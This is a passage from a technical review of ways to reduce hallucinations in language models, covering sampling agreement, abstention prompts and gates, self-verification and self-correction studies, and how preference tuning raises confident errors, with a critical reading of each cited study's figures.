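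These rates are far below Ding's 480, but the remaining errors are hard to remove. In the financial test, the rule accepted 60% of the wrong answers, and 78% of those were identical in every version of the question, so a stricter threshold would do little to remove them. The two models shared 159 of these consistent errors, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. The rule also rejected about two right answers for each wrong answer it rejected. In the contract test, the models had the full text, so the repeated errors came from misreading it rather than missing knowledge.

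### Where agreement is still useful

Agreement is a good guide to when a system can stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once a consensus forms, and it used an average of 20 samples instead of 50 with the same error rate. For mini with chain-of-thought, it used 82% fewer samples. If the first few samples already agree, more of them will rarely change the majority answer, whether it is right or wrong, so the system can use the spared samples on questions where the answers are divided.

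Extra samples can correct some errors on questions where a model's answers differ. On 1,037 practice questions for the American law school admission test, a vote over five answers raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of about 28 errors without making any right answers wrong. Some of the gain may be luck, since GPT-5 scored 98.8% with single answers in another run. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, concludes that voting does little for leading models on this test because they usually repeat their mistakes, though GPT-5's gain is larger than that suggests. In the contract test, voting over three answers brought no clear benefit.

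Sending low-agreement questions to another model helps only if that model is better at them. In Ding's simulation, a system that sent them to a larger model got at most 36% right, while using mini for every question got 40%. GPT-4.1 cost more and was no more accurate.

A system can also ask the model how confident it is. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models, a type that Ding's audit did not include. On GPQA, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.75. Agreement between two samples, averaged with the model's stated confidence, had an AUROC of 0.80. Both signals need only the model's text output, and two samples take a quarter as much compute as eight.

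Disagreement is harder to interpret when a question is vague or has several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested sampling methods on GPT-5.4. One method scored 0.73 (1 is perfect) when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, but between 0.37 and 0.45 when other sources were added. In such cases, asking the user what they meant might work better than drawing more samples.

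Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend that anyone using a consistency filter in a new field first measure the error rate among accepted answers on a small labelled set, and publish that rate with the consistency score.

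## Prompts that tell a model to abstain, check or revise

Telling a model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is too weak is the least compute-intensive way to reduce false answers, since it needs no extra samples. It can also prevent some errors that the model repeats in every sample, such as always picking the same one of two conflicting dates in the supplied documents.

### An instruction compared with a gate

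Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such an instruction with a gate, a program that withholds answers with too little support. The gate uses three signals, each between 0 and 1:

- Agreement (*A*) is the share of three samples that give the most common answer.
- Paraphrase stability (*P*) is the overlap in wording between the answers to the original question and to a reworded one.
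- Citation coverage (*C*) is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the text supplied with the question. It is 0 if there is no text.

The gate combines them into a support deficit:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3

The gate withholds the answer if *S* is above 0.55, so the three signals must average at least 0.45 for it to pass. Suppose two of the three samples agree, the reworded question gives 50% overlap, and 60% of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. *S* is then 0.41, so the answer passes. With no supplied text, *S* would be 0.61 and the gate would withhold the same answer.

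Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten of each of five types. In one type, the supplied text contains the answer. In the other four, the text is empty or lacks the answer, two sources contradict each other, the text covers the right topic but not the answer, or the prompt demands a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The right response to these 40 questions is to abstain. Three older OpenAI models received all 50 questions under each of four conditions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model hallucinated.

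| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 38% | 30% | 50% | None |
| Instruction | 0% | 0% | 6% | 1 in 10 for both GPT-4o models |
| Gate | 20% | 18% | 24% | None |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1 in 10 for both GPT-4o models |

The instruction removed far more errors than the gate did. It is hard to judge how often it causes needless refusals, because the measured rate of 10% comes from one refusal in ten answerable questions, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The mix of questions also favours caution, since a system that refused everything would get 80% of this test right and never hallucinate. In ordinary use, 90 of every 100 questions might have answers, and refusing 10% of those would lose nine correct answers.

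Most of the gate's failures came from questions with contradictory sources. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each gave an unjustified answer to seven of these ten questions despite the gate. The models chose one source and repeated its answer, so agreement was at least 0.67, paraphrase stability at least 0.46 and citation coverage at least 0.26. Even with all three at their lowest, *S* would be 0.54, just inside the limit. Citation coverage makes no difference here because the words of either answer appear in the text.

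Hintsanen concludes that a system needs both mechanisms, but the results on the 50 questions offer little support for this. Adding the gate to the instruction stopped one more wrong answer for GPT-3.5 Turbo and changed nothing for the two GPT-4o models.

The gate played a larger role in a second test, in which Hintsanen used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and supplied no text with them. The instruction made both GPT-4o models abstain every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. With the gate, each of the three models abstained on 98 to 100. However, the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so a program that refused whenever the text was missing would have scored 100%. The gate does nearly the same thing, since citation coverage is 0 for every question. The test therefore shows that the gate can enforce a rule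 that a weaker model ignores, but not that it can tell true answers from false ones.

Hintsanen estimates that the combined system takes about 22 calls per question, compared with one for the instruction. For a model that follows instructions well, these results give little reason to add the gate.

### Testing the question before answering

Another approach is to decide whether to answer before the model writes anything. Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, present SELF-FAMILIARITY, which tests whether a model knows the names and terms in a question. It works in five steps:

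1. A program extracts the concepts from the question, joins fragments that belong together and drops common words.
2. The model explains each concept in a short paragraph.
3. The program masks the concept's own words in the explanation, so that the model can't copy them.
4. The model receives the masked explanation and has to name what it is related to. The program searches for the most probable reply that contains the original concept, and the probability becomes the familiarity score.
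5. The program averages the scores, giving rarer concepts more weight, and stops the model from answering if the average is too low.

In the experiments, each concept had twice the weight of the next most unusual one. If a drug's name scores 0.1 and a more familiar term in the same question scores 0.7, the weighted average is 0.3.

For example, when asked directly about Beyfortus, then a new drug, the small open model Vicuna 13B gave false information without hedging. It also made up an explanation of the name, but it could hardly recover "Beyfortus" from that explanation once the name was masked. The system could then withhold the answer, or look up the drug and give the model the text.

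To test the method, Luo and colleagues collected 515 questions about 180 concepts from fields such as medicine, law and music. They made up 74 of the concepts, so no model could know them. For the rest, GPT-4 compared each model's explanation with a reference and rated how well the model knew the concept. SELF-FAMILIARITY separated familiar from unfamiliar questions with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 on four small open models. The best alternative scored 0.87 on Vicuna but 0.70 to 0.74 on the other three. When people instead of GPT-4 rated Vicuna's knowledge, the method's AUROC was 0.89, still higher than the alternatives.

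These figures measure whether the model is familiar with the subject of a question, which is easier to establish than whether its answer is true. A model can explain who Einstein was and still give the wrong reason for his Nobel Prize. The invented concepts probably also made the test easier. SELF-FAMILIARITY needs token probabilities and control over the search used to generate a reply, so it is zero-resource but not black-box. Luo and colleagues therefore left out models available only through an API.

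### Stating what an answer is worth

A plain instruction to abstain when uncertain does not specify how uncertain the model has to be. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this information to the prompt by stating a payoff for each outcome, and also asks the model to state its confidence. In the main test, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The prompt also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The payoffs are only stated in the prompt, and the model is not trained.

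Zong and colleagues tested each question in two stages. The model first answered or abstained. If it abstained, they then asked for its best guess, which showed whether the abstention had prevented an error or withheld a correct answer. They summarise the result as

*J* = (share of wrong answers withheld) + (share of right answers given) − 1

A model that abstains at random scores about 0 however often it does so, and perfect abstention scores 1.

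The questions came from PopQA, a test that includes many little-known subjects. The table shows the right and wrong answers per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates. In the confidence cut-off method, a program ranks the answers by the model's stated confidence and keeps only the top ones, so that it gives the same number of answers as I-CALM.

| Model | Plain question | "I don't know" allowed | Confidence cut-off | I-CALM |
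|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 453 right, 517 wrong | 226 right, 64 wrong | 382 right, 182 wrong | 364 right, 200 wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 555 right, 444 wrong | 475 right, 229 wrong | 473 right, 233 wrong | 479 right, 227 wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 305 right, 658 wrong | 2 right, 0 wrong | 192 right, 255 wrong | 217 right, 230 wrong |

For GPT-5 mini, I-CALM removes about 317 wrong answers and 89 right ones, or more than three errors for each correct answer lost. The prompt makes the model more selective, but more than a third of the remaining answers are still wrong.

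I-CALM's advantage over simpler methods depends on the model. When told it could say "I don't know", Llama declined nearly every question, and I-CALM corrected this. For Gemini, that permission alone worked almost as well as the whole I-CALM prompt. For GPT-5 mini, the confidence cut-off did better than I-CALM. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved *J* by an average of 28.7% over the strongest comparable method. The average combines an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three.

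Each part of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini's results. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and 43% of its answers were wrong instead of 36%. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25%. Removing the principles raised the share of wrong answers to 42%. In ordinary use, I-CALM needs only one model call, because the forced guess is only used for testing.

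### Rewriting an answer afterwards

Prompts may also be able to make a model repair a doubtful claim instead of withholding it. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses four prompts in a row. The model plans how to check the text, carries out the plan step by step, and answers yes or no to whether the text contains a hallucination. If yes, it rewrites the text using its own analysis. A short description of the task, such as checking a summary against a document, adapts the prompts to different uses.

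In Zhao and Zhang's example, according to one text, a flying accident cut short the career of the pilot Gordon Gollob in 1944. According to another, a car accident in 1943 ended his combat career. The model plans to compare the details, finds that both the year and the type of accident conflict, and changes the second text to match the first. The comparison doesn't show which text is right, only that they disagree.

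On question answering with DeepSeek-V3, HalluClean reportedly reduced hallucinations by 74.0%, compared with 49.0% for a single prompt to find and fix errors. But HalluClean brought only 37.5% of the false answers close to the reference answer, compared with 32.0% for the single prompt. It was therefore much better at flagging false answers than at supplying true ones.

Even the 74% reduction may overstate the repairs. The published detection scores suggest that half of the test answers were false. If so, the model flagged 74% of the false answers, which exactly matches the reported reduction, so the calculation seems to count every flagged false answer as repaired. The same scores imply that the model also flagged about a third of the correct answers, which the last step would then rewrite.

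The success rate also depends on the cut-off for BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts on a scale where 1 is identical. With a required score above 0.85, the success rate was 37.5%. In the preprint, Zhao and Zhang set the cut-off at 0.80, and the rate was 64.5%. A sentence with one wrong name or date can also pass, because the rest of it matches. Supplying background text raised GPT-3.5's detection accuracy with HalluClean from 66.5% to 82.3%.

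### Chain-of-Verification

HalluClean follows work from 2023, when several groups tried having models review their own output. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check its facts, answer those questions, and revise the draft.

For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list. This works because a model can get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about it separately. When the open model Llama 65B made lists of this kind, about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

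The model must answer the checking questions without seeing its draft, because it tends to repeat what the draft says. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of the method on biographies written by Llama 65B. They scored each version by the share of facts that another model, with access to retrieved text, judged to be supported.

| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
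| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question in a separate prompt, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate prompts, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The best version cut the number of unsupported facts in the average biography from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. That is a much better trade-off than most forms of abstention offer. The loss was proportionally larger on the lists, where the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

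Open questions worked better than yes/no questions. In examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. Chain-of-Verification can't correct a fact that the model also gets wrong when asked about it separately. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers in fields such as engineering, where detailed and current information is essential. In the biography test, a system with web search did better on very rare facts, although Chain-of-Verification scored higher overall.

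### The 2023 finding on self-correction

A month after Chain-of-Verification appeared, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite result for reasoning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. Accuracy fell or stayed the same in every test. GPT-4's score on school mathematics dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice common-sense questions dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems may push it towards one of them.

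Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported in several earlier studies to unfair comparisons. Some studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised a right answer and its score could not fall. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

Other studies had compared revision with a single answer, although revision uses more model calls. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated mathematics problems, producing nine responses per problem, they got 83.0% right, while a majority vote over nine independent answers got 88.2%. In another study, the review prompt contained task details that were missing from the first prompt. Adding them to the first prompt raised the score from 53.0 to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

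*Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small test with 13 software design tasks. Adding rules to the first prompt raised average F1 by 4.0 points, but a later review against a different set of rules brought no consistent further benefit.

The two findings from 2023 are compatible. Chain-of-Verification replaces one hard request with several easier questions and hides the draft while the model answers them, so the model can recall facts that the draft missed. Huang's prompts showed the model its whole solution and asked it to judge the reasoning, which is often no easier than solving the problem.

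### Self-correction in newer models

Later research has narrowed this finding. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can correct errors as they write an answer, even without special training for reasoning, when researchers insert those errors into their reasoning. A separate review step may add less when a model already does this.

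In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) retested self-correction on five newer models and found that the benefit depends on how easily the model can check an answer. In one task, SAT, the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but can be checked by substitution. BBEH is a set of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions. The table gives percentages of all questions for two of the models, using the multiple-choice parts of BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam.

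| Test and model | Right before | Right after | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |

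On SAT, the models corrected many errors and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points overall but abandoned about three-quarters of the answers it had got right, which looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more stable, but turned about 27% of its right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of 1.2 points. Questions about obscure facts probably resemble the exam more than SAT, because a model can't check a fact such as a birthday by substituting it into the question.

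Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote that uses the same number of calls, so their results don't settle Huang's objection about compute. More capable models may also benefit less from revision. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that a study by Li from the same year found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are harder to fix.

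### Repairing one kind of error and worsening another

A single hallucination rate can hide such trade-offs. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures four kinds of error separately, using a benchmark of 9,448 items. The model may have stored a wrong or outdated fact, lack the fact, have the facts but reason badly, or break an explicit instruction such as a length limit.

Wu and colleagues tested 24 models, then used Llama 3.1 8B to compare common ways of reducing errors. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, tried the developer's instruction-tuned version, and trained another version on step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The table gives error rates in percent. The baseline is the untuned model with one example.

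| Kind of error | Baseline | No examples | Three examples | Instruction tuning | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stored facts | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing facts | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Broken instructions | 35.3 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

Reasoning training reduced errors in mathematics by 5.9 points but raised the other three rates by 18 to 27 points. Instruction tuning improved those three rates and left mathematics almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues conclude that common strategies strengthen one ability at the expense of others. Their evidence comes mostly from the last column, and training a small model on a narrow set of mathematics problems may do more damage than a developer's broader training would.

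The main result for prompting is that examples made little difference. Going from no examples to three changed each rate by at most 1.5 points, and five examples didn't help on GPQA-diamond in the Finch-ZK experiment. Examples can demonstrate a format, but they rarely contain the particular fact that a model lacks. Asking for step-by-step explanations brought no consistent gains on PRISM either.

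### What a prompt needs from the model

A model can respond to an instruction without following it exactly. In a test that apparently left out I-CALM's five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. A model following this literally would answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong stayed about the same, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. When they instead offered 40 points for abstaining, far more than any answer could earn, the model still gave 68% of its correct answers. Developers can use payoffs to make a model more or less cautious, but not to set a precise error rate.

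The model also has to judge its own knowledge. In the SELF-FAMILIARITY experiments, Luo and colleagues asked each model whether it recognised the concepts in a question. Vicuna's replies had an AUROC of 0.81, but those of Falcon 7B and Alpaca 7B scored 0.51 and 0.52, no better than guessing. These are weak models from 2023, and newer ones can give more useful estimates, as GPT-5 mini's results with a confidence cut-off show.

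Finally, results often depend more than they should on the prompt's wording. When Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts, one round of review lowered GPT-4 Turbo's common-sense score from 84.0% to 81.5% with two of them and to 74.5% with the third. Llama 2's mathematics score fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that self-correction does work if the temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. But Huang and colleagues had run both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, and accuracy fell even with a prompt that told the model to assume the answer could be either correct or incorrect.

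Hintsanen used only one wording of the instruction to abstain, so another version might refuse more or fewer answerable questions. A prompt may also need retesting when the model changes, since Gemini and Llama responded so differently to the same permission to say "I don't know".

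## Preference tuning and confident errors

Turning a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chatbot can weaken the signs of doubt that sampling relies on. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then apply preference tuning, using RLHF or DPO. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that this training is a main cause of false answers given with near certainty, and that test-time methods can do little about them.

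### Confident errors before and after tuning

Huang, Li and colleagues compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each model gave its most likely answer. If the answer has *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, its confidence is their geometric mean:

*c* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*)

A wrong answer counts as a confident error if *c* is at least 0.95. Because *c* is an average per token, the probability of the whole answer can be lower. For example, an answer with token probabilities of 0.88, 0.99 and 0.99 has a *c* of 0.952, but the model would produce it only 86% of the time.

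The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Wrong per 1,000 confident answers, base | Wrong per 1,000 confident answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 39 | 248 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 26 | 256 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 26 | 107 |
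| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 32 | 105 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 37 | 235 |

Confident errors increased partly because the tuned models gave 2 to 4 times as many confident answers as the base models, including many more correct ones. But each confident answer was also 3 to 10 times as likely to be wrong. Grading mistakes can't explain this, because two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

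The paper's tables disagree about tuning's effect on accuracy and the size of the increase in confident errors. In the main table, tuning lowers every model's accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, but in an appendix table covering four of the same pairs, it raises accuracy for all four. Confident errors for Qwen3 8B increase 35-fold in the main table but 10-fold in the appendix. Differences in the prompts may explain these discrepancies. Both tables show at least a tenfold increase in confident errors for every pair, so the increase is well supported, though its exact size is uncertain.

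### The effect of chat formatting

A tuned model normally receives each question in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Huang, Li and colleagues also gave three tuned models the question without this format, to test whether the format caused the errors.

| Model | Base | Tuned, bare question | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
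| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so tuning has an effect of its own. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but their counts don't support this, because removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included two worked examples, while the tuned models were given only the question.

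A separate study found a smaller role for the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into bands by confidence and each band is weighted by its number of answers. If half the answers have 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 50% confidence and are right 50% of the time, the error is 10 points. Tuning added an average of 13.1 points to the error, and the chat format added another 2.7.

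The same study found a way to undo some of the damage. Tuned models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it, by an average of 18 percentage points when the researchers asked for a percentage. A developer can therefore copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be right. This takes one extra call and requires access only to the model's text output. It makes the stated confidence more realistic, but that confidence may still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

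### Which stage of training causes the errors

Huang, Li and colleagues also studied Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

| Version | Confident errors | Wrong per 1,000 confident answers |
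|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 42 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 80 |
| After DPO | 621 | 116 |
| After verifiable rewards | 852 | 135 |

Supervised fine-tuning multiplied confident errors by about four, DPO by 2.4 and verifiable rewards by 1.4. Preference tuning therefore made the problem worse in this series, but the increase began with supervised fine-tuning. A second series, based on Mistral 7B, is harder to interpret because answer length changed greatly between stages. In a full sentence, ordinary words such as "the" can lower the average probability even if the model assigns a high probability to the fact itself.

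*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper difference between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and compared the share of samples in the largest group with accuracy. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while many tuned models were overconfident. In one series based on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version did not.

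Their explanation is that base training penalises a model for misplaced confidence. Suppose a model answers a set of questions that each have two possible answers. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% each time, but is right only 60% of the time. The average training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, so training tends to make the correction. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't.

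*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast when Qwen3 4B is trained both ways on the same data. It is a weaker test of ordinary preference tuning, though, because the rejected answer to each trivia question was blank.

RLHF also trains a language model to sound sure if the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models had this bias whether or not the answers were right.

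### Sampling from a tuned model

Huang, Li and colleagues tested whether repeated sampling would expose the confident errors by drawing ten more answers to each question at temperature 0.7. For Mistral 7B, 68.4% of the errors recurred. They report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on tuned ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

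The 0.51 figure can't hold for tuned models in general, because semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 on the six models in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, all of which were tuned. The 0.51 probably applies only to answers with at least 95% confidence. Right and wrong answers in that group both tend to have an entropy near zero, so entropy does little to distinguish them.

Temperature also affects how often confident errors recur. At temperature 1, which SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use, only 44% of Mistral's confident errors and 50% of Qwen's recurred. The reported AUROC for agreement between samples was still low, at 0.55 for Mistral and 0.53 for Qwen. However, for Qwen at temperature 0.7, one table lists an AUROC of 0.52 and also lists the method as catching 95% of the errors without flagging any right answers. The second result would imply an AUROC of at least 0.95,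 so one of them must be wrong.

Other evidence supports the view that tuning can make samples more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers from each of two versions of Qwen3 14B to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of the questions for the base version and 28.5% for the tuned version. Any score based on differences between samples is useless for such questions.

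The effect varied greatly between models. The share was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3 after preference tuning and verifiable rewards. These figures also depend on how the researcher groups the answers. Across the full set of 790 questions, grouping by shared letter pairs put all ten answers in one group for 40% of questions, while grouping by similar meaning did so for 79%.

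*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, was more sensitive to wording than its base version. Rewording a question may therefore reveal some uncertainty that no longer appears in repeated samples, as with SAC3's question about prime numbers.

### Five test-time defences

Huang, Li and colleagues then tested whether a developer could remove confident errors without retraining. Besides self-correction and self-consistency, they tried three methods. A defensive prompt tells the model to reply "I do not know" if it isn't completely sure. DoLa adjusts the model's final predictions using predictions from its earlier layers. Entropy thresholding rejects answers whose token probabilities are too spread out. The table gives the results for the tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which started with 324 confident errors.

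| Defence | Access needed | Confident errors removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | Text | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Self-correction | Text | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | Text | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa | Weights | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Entropy threshold | Token probabilities | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The paper requires a defence to keep at least 97% of correct answers, and states that all five defences remove between 4.8% and 8.3% of confident errors under that condition. However, only three meet the condition, since the defensive prompt loses more than a third of the correct answers and self-correction loses almost a fifth.

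The table also leaves out every wrong answer with less than 95% confidence. Confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the five tuned models' wrong answers in the main experiment. Sampling works best on less confident errors, where the model's answers are more likely to vary. The results therefore don't show how much any of these methods would reduce hallucinations overall.

An appendix gives separate results for four tuned models, each tested on equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers. Self-consistency with five samples removed between 1.5% and 6.3% of the errors. Simply running Mistral again removed 3.7%, so these small reductions may be partly noise.

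The defensive prompt had a much larger effect on Qwen3 8B, removing 74.8% of its confident errors and keeping 65.2% of its correct answers. The main table gives the same 65.2% for Llama, so the table may combine results from different models.

Qwen's result also shows how much depends on the 97% condition. In the main experiment, tuned Qwen3 8B gave 5,140 confident right answers and 1,768 confident wrong ones. If the prompt worked equally well on all of them, it would remove about 1,320 wrong answers and 1,790 right ones, reducing the share of errors among its confident answers from 26% to 12%. Losing so many correct answers would be unacceptable in a trivia app but might be reasonable where a false answer is dangerous. Self-correction made Tülu 3's DPO version abandon 99.5% of its confident errors, but also 98% of its correct answers.

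Even among confident answers, the exact probability helped separate right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen. Rejecting the least certain fifth of these answers could reduce the error rate from 25% to 22% for Mistral and from 26% to 21% for Qwen. Supplying a passage with the correct fact helped much more, correcting about 57% of Mistral's confident errors after an adjustment for formatting, although 32% stayed wrong.

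Tuning also leaves some information about truth inside the model. Classifiers trained on the middle layers of Mistral 7B separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.77 to 0.81, and additional DPO barely changed this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a pattern of internal activity linked to confidence in a base model could also raise or lower the tuned version's stated confidence. A developer with access to a model's weights may be able to detect likely errors even when the model's text no longer expresses doubt.

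### The DPO loss and the proposed cap

DPO starts with a frozen copy of the model and pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let *P*(*w*) and *P*(*l*) be the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and *P*₀(*w*) and *P*₀(*l*) the probabilities from the frozen copy. DPO measures how far the gap between the answers has widened:

*D* = ln(*P*(*w*) / *P*₀(*w*)) − ln(*P*(*l*) / *P*₀(*l*))

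The loss for the pair is

*L* = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−*βD*)))

where *β* controls how strongly the frozen copy restrains the model. The pressure to increase *D* further is *β* / (1 + exp(*βD*)), which shrinks as *D* grows but never reaches zero.

Suppose *β* is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. *D* rises from 0 to 4.6 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, but the pressure is still 77% of its initial strength. The formula does not depend on whether the preferred answer is true. If both answers were guesses at an obscure birthday, DPO would keep widening the gap between them.

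Huang, Li and colleagues present this as a proof that DPO drives a model towards certainty on facts it doesn't know, but the formula concerns only the pairs used in training. They trained on general chat answers and tested on unrelated factual questions, so their evidence that confidence spreads from one to the other is experimental. *Common Pitfalls of Margin-based Preference Optimization in Language Model Alignment* explains that losses of this type specify only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so the probabilities of both can fall together.

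The proposed remedy replaces *βD* in the loss with the smaller of *βD* and a cap:

*M* = *M*₀ exp(−*γH* / ln *V*)

Here *H* is the entropy of the frozen copy's first token, *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and *M*₀ and *γ* are settings (3.8 and 1 in the main text). Once *βD* exceeds *M*, the loss for that pair stops changing, so the pair no longer affects training. The more uncertain the frozen copy was, the sooner this happens.

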